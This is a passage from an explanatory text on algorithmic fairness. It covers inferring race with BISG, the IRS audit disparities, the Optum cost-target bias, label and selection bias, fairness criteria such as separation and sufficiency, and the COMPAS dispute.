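Mortgage records include race, so Chen and colleagues could compare both estimates with the true gaps in about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, using the census tract as the proxy. Labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and stricter cut-offs made the error larger. A cut-off of 90 percent discarded 63 percent of applicants. Weighting understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their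 Black or Hispanic neighbours. Computing both estimates therefore seems sensible, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) did in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of a fintech platform. Agreement between them is reassuring but doesn't prove either right, since both overstate the gap in the table's middle row.

Many audits use regression to compare people with similar risk factors. Xin and colleagues show that when group labels are inferred, each group's estimated effect is a mixture of the true effects for everyone given that label, including people from other groups. This pulls the estimates towards the majority group, even if most labels are correct. Using North Carolina voter records and car insurance premiums, they also found that labelling errors varied with an area's racial makeup and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after the usual adjustments. The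 final estimate could therefore be too small or too large.

Weighting by BISG probabilities assumes that the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same name and location, which is close to assuming away the disparity being measured. A correction called BIRDiE uses the same probabilities but assumes instead that the outcome is unrelated to name among people of the same race and location. *ℓBISG* describes this assumption as often more plausible, although it can fail if names correlate with social class within a racial group.

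### Bounds

Suppose one dataset links proxies for race to decisions and another links the same proxies to race, but neither links race to decisions. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that several different disparities fit such data equally well unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decisions. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot determine which disparity is correct.

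One can still calculate the range. In the table's middle row, the rich neighbourhood has 100 people, 70 of them in group A, and the lender approves 73. All 70 could have loans, and at least 43 must, because only 30 approvals can go to group B. In general, if a share *p* of a neighbourhood belongs to a group and the lender approves a share *q*, the share who are both in the group and approved is at least the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1, and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. In the poor neighbourhood, where the lender approves 27 people, between 0 and 27 of them belong to group A. Adding the two neighbourhoods puts group A's approval rate between 43 and 97 percent and group B's between 3 and 57 percent. The two rates add up to 100 percent because there are 100 loans and each group has 100 people, so the gap could be anything from 94 points in group A's favour to 14 points in group B's.

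Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range of possible disparities they calculated included the true gap but also zero, so these proxies could not show whether a disparity existed. Genetic variants were stronger proxies in a test of an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They predicted both race and the right dose well enough to establish the direction of one disparity. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended it less often to Asian patients than to others.

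An analyst who assumes nothing about how proxies, race and decisions are related can justify reporting only the bounds. Narrower bounds require an assumption, and the strongest support for making one comes from a study that could test it.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, based on first name, surname and census block group (an area of 600 to 3,000 people). All three were available for 73 percent of returns.

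To check the probabilities, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race. The probabilities agreed reasonably well with reported race overall, but seemed somewhat too low for Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers.

The bounds that Kallus and colleagues propose were too wide here to show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. Elzayn and colleagues instead paired two estimates that they expected to err in opposite directions. One weights taxpayers by probability. The other is the slope of a regression line that relates audits to the probability of being Black. If *D* is the true gap in audit rates, *Y* is 1 for an audited taxpayer, *B* is 1 for a Black taxpayer and *b* is the estimated probability, then in a large sample:

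weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

regression estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, those who are Black face more audits. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true disparity lies between them. Both were positive in the North Carolina data, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

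The weighted estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were thus audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap was wider among taxpayers who claimed the EITC, at 1.96 to 2.90 points, so it is not explained only by Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often and the IRS auditing its claimants heavily. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the gap was far smaller, at 0.10 to 0.18 points, although the upper figure is less secure because the test in North Carolina could not confirm its sign condition for this group.

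The researchers then asked how the gap would change if the IRS predicted something else. The agency's main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which can produce a payment to the taxpayer. An alternative is to look for the total tax that a person underreports, from any source. The researchers simulated both targets using about 72,000 random audits that the IRS conducts for research. Each simulation audits 1.45 percent of EITC claimants, the actual rate.

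| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

No agency could apply the rules in the "true" rows, because it learns the true amounts only by auditing, but these rows help separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors. The gap reverses when the target changes from credit overclaims to total underreporting. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and such errors produce large credit overclaims. The largest total underreporting came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.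 Prediction errors also seem to add to the disparity, because predicted overclaims produce a wider gap than true ones.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive, since auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed staff the agency might have to conduct fewer audits. The simulations use the researchers' own models because the details of the real ones are confidential. Elzayn and colleagues cite an independent study of residents of tax-subsidised apartments that also found evidence of the disparity.

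### Measuring without revealing individual records

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built by LinkedIn estimates disparities without letting any one team see a member's identity, race probabilities and outcomes together.

1. One team holds BISG probabilities, and a product team holds the scores and outcomes of the model under test. Both encrypt their member identifiers, each with its own key, and then encrypt the other's list. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member on both lists ends up with the same code, and the teams can match records without exchanging names.
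2. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a scheme that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The other team multiplies each encrypted outcome by a race probability and adds up the results without being able to read them.
3. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the individual data.

Weighting suits this design because a weighted average can be computed from little more than sums. The system also uses the race reported by the few members who gave it, but first replaces some answers at random so that no one can be sure what any member reported. With six categories, it keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 2, it would keep about 60 percent of answers.

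Encryption protects members' privacy but does not reduce the bias in BISG, so a perfectly private calculation still gives a disparity of 18.4 points in the example where the true disparity is 10.

### Objections to inferring race

The sharpest dispute followed a 2013 case in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Staff of the House Committee on Financial Services wrote a report with "junk science" in its title. The critics had some grounds, since later studies of mortgages, where race is known, found that BISG tended to overstate disparities. But the direction of the error depends on the method and the data, so the finding is a reason to report a range and check it against cases where race is known, not proof that there was no disparity in car loans.

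Measurement also carries a risk of misuse. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from aggregate results or use a fairness dataset to discriminate, and that the company could lose its users' trust or face legal trouble. These harms would fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect. Osoba and colleagues respond that biases would go undetected without any measurement. LinkedIn tried relying on its volunteers alone, with a statistical correction for who volunteers. This method correctly identified the direction of the bias but did not reliably estimate its size.

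Some people also object to a company deciding what race they are. Weighting partly addresses this objection because it never assigns anyone a single race, but it still relies on the categories in the census tables. The tax study counted people who report more than one race as non-Black. *ℓBISG* proposes a way to cover groups that the tables omit, using lists of names associated with each group and the similarity between names. This would help an auditor estimate who belongs to smaller groups, but anyone else with a list of names could do the same.

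## What causes the disparities?

A model can select groups at different rates even if nobody intends it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) goes through the steps of building a model to find where this can happen. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which summarizes that work for the EEOC, sorts the resulting models into two kinds. Some are "too good", because they accurately predict an outcome that is more common in one group, and others are "not good enough", because their data are faulty or incomplete. An accurate model of something the job requires may well pass the business necessity test, while a faulty model has at least one obvious alternative, which is a corrected version of the same model.

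### Different base rates

Better predictions cannot remove a disparity that comes from a real difference in outcomes between groups. If the lender from the earlier sections had a perfect model and approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, so the impact ratio would still be 0.67.

The organisation that uses a model may control some of the factors that determine base rates. Barocas and Selbst note that an employer can affect who succeeds in a job, for example by offering more training or making the workplace easier for parents. A model built on data about past employees does not account for such changes.

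### A badly chosen target

An employer who wants "good" employees must define "good" by something measurable, such as sales or length of service, and each definition may favour a different group. In the tax audit study, changing the target reversed the racial gap. The best-known example of a bad target comes from American health care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined commercial software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race.

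The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically marked patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

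The software predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All of them had insurance, so the researchers suggest other explanations, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a target, because it is reliable and easy to measure.

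Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same features, again excluding race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

| Target | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
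| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7 percent under the original software to 46.5 percent, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, so the table is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

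Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. These figures come from a joint experiment with the researchers, who hoped to include the improvement in a later version, and not from a product already in hospitals. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the company behind the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other data to select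 patients. The AI Incident Database includes a press report about a letter from New York's financial and health regulators to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company.

### Labels that record biased decisions

Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. Barocas and Selbst warn that if an employer has always rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will do the same. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes how Amazon trained a recruiting model on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce. The model favoured men's résumés and penalised women's.

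A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police arrest the defendant again. Suppose 30 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. The rearrest rates are then 18 and 12 percent. A model trained on arrests would rate the first group as 1.5 times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

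Using arrests to measure offending can work against Black defendants for some crimes and in their favour for others. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. But its own analysis of about 3.5 million violent offences in 16 states between 2007 and 2016 found that police arrested 56 percent of white offenders and 42 percent of Black offenders. The gap was wide for robbery (36 and 19 percent) and small for rape (27 and 25 percent).

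Geography explains much of the racial difference in arrest rates for simple assault. In Memphis, 89 percent of offenders were Black, and 26 percent of assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57 percent of offenders were Black, and 54 percent of assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The study covers only offences known to police that involved one offender and one victim. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), however, finds racial bias in the arrests behind the COMPAS data, similar in size to earlier estimates that used other measures of criminality. An analyst therefore has to check the direction of the error in arrest data for each type of offence and each place.

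When labels are biased, extra information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain this by comparing people who have the same arrest record but live in different neighbourhoods. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and for a fifth in the second's, so the first has probably committed 4 offences and the second 10. If everyone's offending then moves halfway back towards an average of 4, the first person will commit another 4 offences and the second another 7. That leads to an average of 2 arrests for the first and 1.4 for the second. A model that includes neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, but it ranks the two in the wrong order if the aim is to predict crime.

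Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a feature out of a model improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in every other feature, that feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This rule holds exactly if the model's prediction is linear in the feature. It is hard to apply because nobody has recorded the true outcome. When they applied it to 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate the true offending, and whether including location improved predictions depended on their assumptions.

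A more direct test of the idea was possible on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, because it includes patients' later illnesses. The test compared two models trained to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

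### Too few examples from one group

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total number of errors, so a large group influences the result more than a small one. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who do a job well but have different credentials from their younger colleagues.

Suppose an employer has records of 900 younger and 100 older employees, and half of each group perform well. A certain certificate helps predict performance only among younger employees, where 80 percent of good performers and 20 percent of the others hold it. Among older employees, 20 percent hold it regardless of performance. Long experience helps predict performance only among older employees, where 80 percent of good performers and 20 percent of the others have it. Among younger employees, half have it regardless of performance.

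If the model can use only one of these features, it uses the certificate, because choosing certificate holders produces 230 errors in the 1,000 records and choosing experienced people produces 470. It then selects 50 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older ones. With 500 records from each group, the two rules would make the same number of errors. A more flexible model could use both features, but it would need enough older employees in the data to detect that experience matters for them.

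A sample can also come from a different population than the one the system is used on. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), jurisdictions across the United States use a risk assessment system developed with data on 452 defendants in Ohio. In medicine, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites the Framingham heart-risk score, which performed well for white people of European descent but overestimated the average risk of others.

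### Features that predict less well for one group

More records do not help if the features are poor predictors for a group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a test, and 50 in each group can do the job. The test distinguishes those 50 from the others well in group A but poorly in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able people who pass | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other people who pass | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
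| Chance that someone who passes is able | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Chance that someone who fails is able | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |

An employer scores two equally able groups of 100 people with a model that uses group membership. In group A, half the people score 90 percent and half score 10 percent. In group B, half score 60 percent and half score 40 percent. All the scores are accurate and both groups average 50 percent, but group B's scores are closer to that average. With a threshold of 70 percent, the employer selects 50 people from group A and nobody from group B. With a threshold of 30 percent, it selects 50 people from group A and all 100 from group B.

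The same thing happens with graded tests. If skill and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of a person's skill is:

estimated skill = group average + *r* × (test result − group average)

The test's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in results that reflects real skill. Suppose both groups have an average skill of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and *r* is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A test result of 70 then gives an estimated skill of 66 in group A and 58 in group B. In each group, 15.9 percent of people have a true skill above 60, but the estimate exceeds 60 for 13.2 percent of group A and 5.7 percent of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.43.

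Features may be less informative for one group because they are too coarse. Barocas and Selbst describe employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's college. Members of some groups attend famous colleges less often, so a college's reputation does little to identify the able applicants among them. More detailed information would help, but an employer may not want to pay for it.

Other features contain errors that differ by group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and are less accurate for some racial groups than for others. The Leadership Conference explains that the tenant-screening program in the SafeRent case did not account for housing authorities paying about 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent. The program therefore underestimated what voucher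 holders, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, could afford.

### Selective labels

The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans, and a court can observe misconduct before trial only among defendants it releases.

In the lending example, 80 percent of approved applicants repay in both groups, so the groups look equally creditworthy in the lender's records, although their true base rates are 60 and 40 percent. If we know nothing about the refused applicants, group A's base rate could be anywhere from 48 percent (if none of them would repay) to 88 percent (if all of them would), and group B's could be from 32 to 92 percent. The lender therefore cannot tell from its records which group has the higher base rate.

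Selective labels can also preserve an old disparity. Suppose loan officers used to approve self-employed people in group A but refuse almost all of those in group B. A model trained on those loans would have little data on self-employed people in group B. If the model continues to refuse them, the lender will never collect the repayment data that could correct it.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines what analysts can learn when outcomes are missing for people who were refused. Analysts usually assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those who were refused would have had the same outcomes as those who were selected. This is plausible if the decision depended only on those features, but not if a loan officer also relied on an impression from an interview. Even without this assumption, Liu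 and colleagues can sometimes use the data to construct an alternative to an existing model that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

A lender could also collect the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants at random, as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random for research. The lender loses money when these applicants default, and a court could hardly release defendants at random.

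### Why deleting group membership rarely removes a disparity

The health-care software did not use race, and none of the causes above requires a model to use it. If people with low incomes default more often in both groups, and group B has lower incomes, then a model that uses only income will approve a smaller share of group B.

A model can also reconstruct group membership from other features. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and three features, such as a postcode, a type of school and a first language, are each twice as common in B. If the features are independent within each group, a person known to have one of them has a 67 percent chance of belonging to B, and a person with all three has an 89 percent chance. With dozens of features, the model may have almost the same information as if it were given the group itself. Barocas's *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019) calls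 these "redundant encodings". For the same reason, Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* concludes that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect people effectively.

Deleting proxies for group membership as well would remove useful information. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay in a job, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because residential segregation links distance to race, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept it. They see no obvious way to decide how strong a link to group membership is too strong, or how useful a feature must be to justify keeping it.

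Deletion can also make predictions less accurate. In the job test above, a model that cannot distinguish the groups assigns a score of 75 percent to everyone who passes, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. With the threshold at 70 percent, the employer selects 50 people from each group. This removes the disparity, but 45 of those selected from group A can do the job, compared with 30 from group B.

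In other cases, deleting race makes the predictions worse and also hurts the disadvantaged group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants reported a family history of the disease less often than white participants (5.9 versus 8.4 percent), even though slightly more of them developed it within ten years (1.5 versus 1.3 percent). After adjustment for age, white participants who reported a family history had 74 percent higher odds of cancer than those who did not, while a reported history made no detectable difference among Black participants. The likely reason is that Black patients' family histories are less complete, so the lack of a reported case is weaker evidence of low risk.

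A model that predicted cancer risk without using race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent, which could bring more Black patients in for screening. Among Black participants, the model became only slightly better at ranking people who developed cancer above people who did not, with the probability of a correct ranking rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not improve predictions if the label is biased.

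### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause suggests a different check, and several of the checks require data that the model's developers did not originally collect.

| Suspected cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different base rates | Compare the groups' outcomes using a trustworthy label |
| Badly chosen target | Compare people with the same score on a better measure of the real goal |
| Biased labels | Compare the labels with independent evidence, such as surveys of crime victims |
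| Too few examples | Add records from the smaller group and see whether its errors decrease |
| Less informative features | Train a separate model for each group on the same number of records and compare the errors |
| Selective labels | Select some people at random from those the model would refuse |

If adding records for a group stops reducing its errors, the features or labels are a more likely cause of the remaining errors than the sample size. A small amount of better data may be enough to detect a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the health-cost case and found that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify which of the three targets produced the least bias.

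Several causes often act together, and an analyst may not be able to assign each a fixed share of the disparity. In *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025), a study of US health spending, the contributions of individual factors do not add up to the total disparity.

Some explanations fit the data equally well. In the bail example, unequal policing produced rearrest rates of 18 and 12 percent, but the rates would be the same if 36 and 24 percent reoffended and the police arrested half of the offenders in each group. More arrest records will not show which explanation is correct, and a model trained on arrests will do well in ordinary accuracy tests either way. Statistical adjustment does not reliably distinguish them either. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's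 race changed with the sample and sometimes reversed direction.

Even accurate labels may not show why groups differ. Barocas and Selbst describe a hostile workplace where the employer rates everyone by the same formal standard. If the hostility makes some employees perform worse, their low ratings are correct, and a model trained on those ratings will accurately predict that similar applicants would do badly there.

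## Which fairness criteria look beyond selection rates?

Selection rates don't measure outcomes, such as whether borrowers repay. The lender in the example approves 60 percent of group A and only 40 percent of group B, but in both groups it approves 80 percent of the people who would repay. Whether it looks fair depends on which rates one compares. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, often with several names for the same one, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Most criteria that compare groups belong to one of three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency.

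| Family | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Selection rate (demographic parity) | 60% | 40% | No |
| Separation | True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Separation | False positive rate (equalized odds requires this as well) | 30% | 13.3% | No |
| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value (predictive parity) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
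| Sufficiency | Share of refused applicants who would repay (full sufficiency requires this as well) | 30% | 13.3% | No |

### Independence

Demographic parity requires P(*ŷ* = 1 | *a* = A) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *a* = B), so the decision is independent of the group (*ŷ* ⊥ *a*). It addresses the complaint that a group receives less than its share of something valuable. The formula does not use the outcome *y*, so biased labels cannot distort the comparison, and a lender can calculate both rates from ordinary records.

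A test that compares only selection rates would fail a perfect model if the groups' base rates differed. It would pass a lender that picked creditworthy people in one group and chose at random in the other, as long as the selection rates matched. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes both objections. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) adds that an employer could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to justify not hiring from it later. It also reports a milder version, in which firms apparently interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

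Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates among people who share the same value of some legitimate factor *l*, so P(*ŷ* = 1 | *l*, *a*) must be the same for both groups. It addresses the complaint, usually from the lender, that the raw gap merely reflects a difference in something like income. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B have high incomes, and the lender approves 75 percent of high earners and 25 percent of everyone else in each group. The lender meets the criterion, even though the overall approval rates are 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B.

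The result then depends on which factors count as legitimate. Duke Power's diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court ruled against in *Griggs*, would pass if having a diploma counted as a legitimate factor, because the requirement treats all graduates alike and all non-graduates alike.

### Separation

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, *a*) must be the same in each group. It addresses the complaint of a creditworthy person who was refused and would have had a better chance in the other group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this criterion, which a perfect model can always satisfy, as an alternative to demographic parity. The lender meets it by approving 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group (480 of 600 and 320 of 400).

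Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If the lender also approved all 600 people in group B who would default, it would still meet the criterion, but those people would have debts they could not pay.

Equalized odds rules this out by requiring equal false positive rates as well. It is written *ŷ* ⊥ *a* | *y*, which means that among people with the same outcome, the decision is independent of the group. The lender doesn't meet this criterion because it approves 30 percent of future defaulters in group A and 13.3 percent in group B.

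The choice between these criteria and demographic parity matters on real data, as Hardt and colleagues found with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not default, a single threshold for everyone made Black people much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people. Equalizing the selection rates reversed this, making Black non-defaulters more likely to qualify.

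A false positive rate also depends on who happens to be in the pool. Imagine that another 500 people from group A apply, none of whom could repay, and the lender refuses them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 120/400 to 120/900, or 13.3 percent, which is exactly group B's rate. The lender now satisfies equalized odds, although it has not changed its decision on a single one of the original applicants. (Group A's selection rate falls to 40 percent too, so demographic parity is just as easy to reach this way.)

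Both separation criteria assume the label is correct. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy them no matter how unequal the policing behind those arrests was. Checking them also requires outcomes for people the lender refused, which the lender doesn't have.

### Sufficiency

Equal error rates do not make a prediction equally reliable for both groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with invented parole figures in which the false positive and false negative rates are 40 percent for both sexes. Because a larger share of the men reoffend, 57 percent of the men predicted to succeed on parole fail, compared with 40 percent of the women predicted to succeed. An official who knew this would give less weight to predictions of success for men.

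Predictive parity addresses that complaint by requiring positive predictive value, P(*y* = 1 | *ŷ* = 1, *a*), to be equal across groups. The lender meets this criterion because 80 percent of approved applicants in each group repay, which it can check from its own records. But it would still meet the criterion if it approved only ten people in group B, eight of whom repaid, and turned away the other 392 of the group's 400 creditworthy applicants.

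Full sufficiency, *y* ⊥ *a* | *ŷ*, requires the outcome to be independent of group membership given the decision, for refusals as well as approvals. Of the people the lender refuses, 120 of 400 in group A would repay, compared with 80 of 600 in group B. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a bad risk in group A, and the lender does not meet the criterion.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores, requiring that P(*y* = 1 | *s*, *a*) not depend on *a*. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the actual probability, so that 80 percent of people who score 0.80 repay. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett treat calibration within groups as the form sufficiency takes in yes-or-no prediction, and equalized odds as the form separation takes.

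The lender's tables record only decisions, so to check calibration we have to fill in some scores. The following ones fit the tables.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: would repay | Group B: people | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| 0.35 | 320 | 112 (35%) | 80 | 28 (35%) |
| 0.10 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 520 | 52 (10%) |

These scores are calibrated in the strict sense, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the lender's original decisions. Those decisions still fail full sufficiency, because most refused applicants score 0.35 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

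Changing the threshold can also break predictive parity. At a threshold of 0.3, the lender would approve 920 people in group A, of whom 592 (64 percent) would repay, and 480 in group B, of whom 348 (72.5 percent) would repay. This example shows that a calibrated score need not satisfy predictive parity at every threshold, as Hardt and colleagues note. Stanford MSE 125 is wrong to state that it does.

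A lender can also discriminate crudely with calibrated scores. It could ignore its data on individuals and give everyone in group A a score of 0.60 and everyone in group B a score of 0.40. These scores are calibrated because they match the groups' base rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became widely known in 2016, when *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article, argued that COMPAS, a risk score that Broward County used in bail decisions, was biased against Black defendants.

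ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those scored before trial, and matched them with court and jail records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted a score of 5 or above (medium or high) as a prediction of reoffending. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, including the 6,150 Black and white defendants in this table.

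| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174/3,696 = 58.8% | 854/2,454 = 34.8% |
| Of those not rearrested, scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 805/1,795 = 44.9% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| Of those rearrested, scored low (false negative rate) | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
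| Of those scored medium or high, rearrested (positive predictive value) | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates, which showed that COMPAS failed separation. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have had a low score.

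Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded that the tool satisfied sufficiency. A medium or high score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates in both groups. ProPublica replied that this criterion reflected the perspective of the judges who used the product, and that the defendants it wrongly classified saw it very differently.

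Both sides calculated correctly but used different denominators. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants. Those errors affected 44.9 percent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 23.5 percent of the white defendants who were not rearrested. As a share of the defendants flagged in each group, they were 37.0 percent for Black defendants and 40.9 percent for white defendants. When base rates differ between groups, as they did here, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both sides, as the next section proves.

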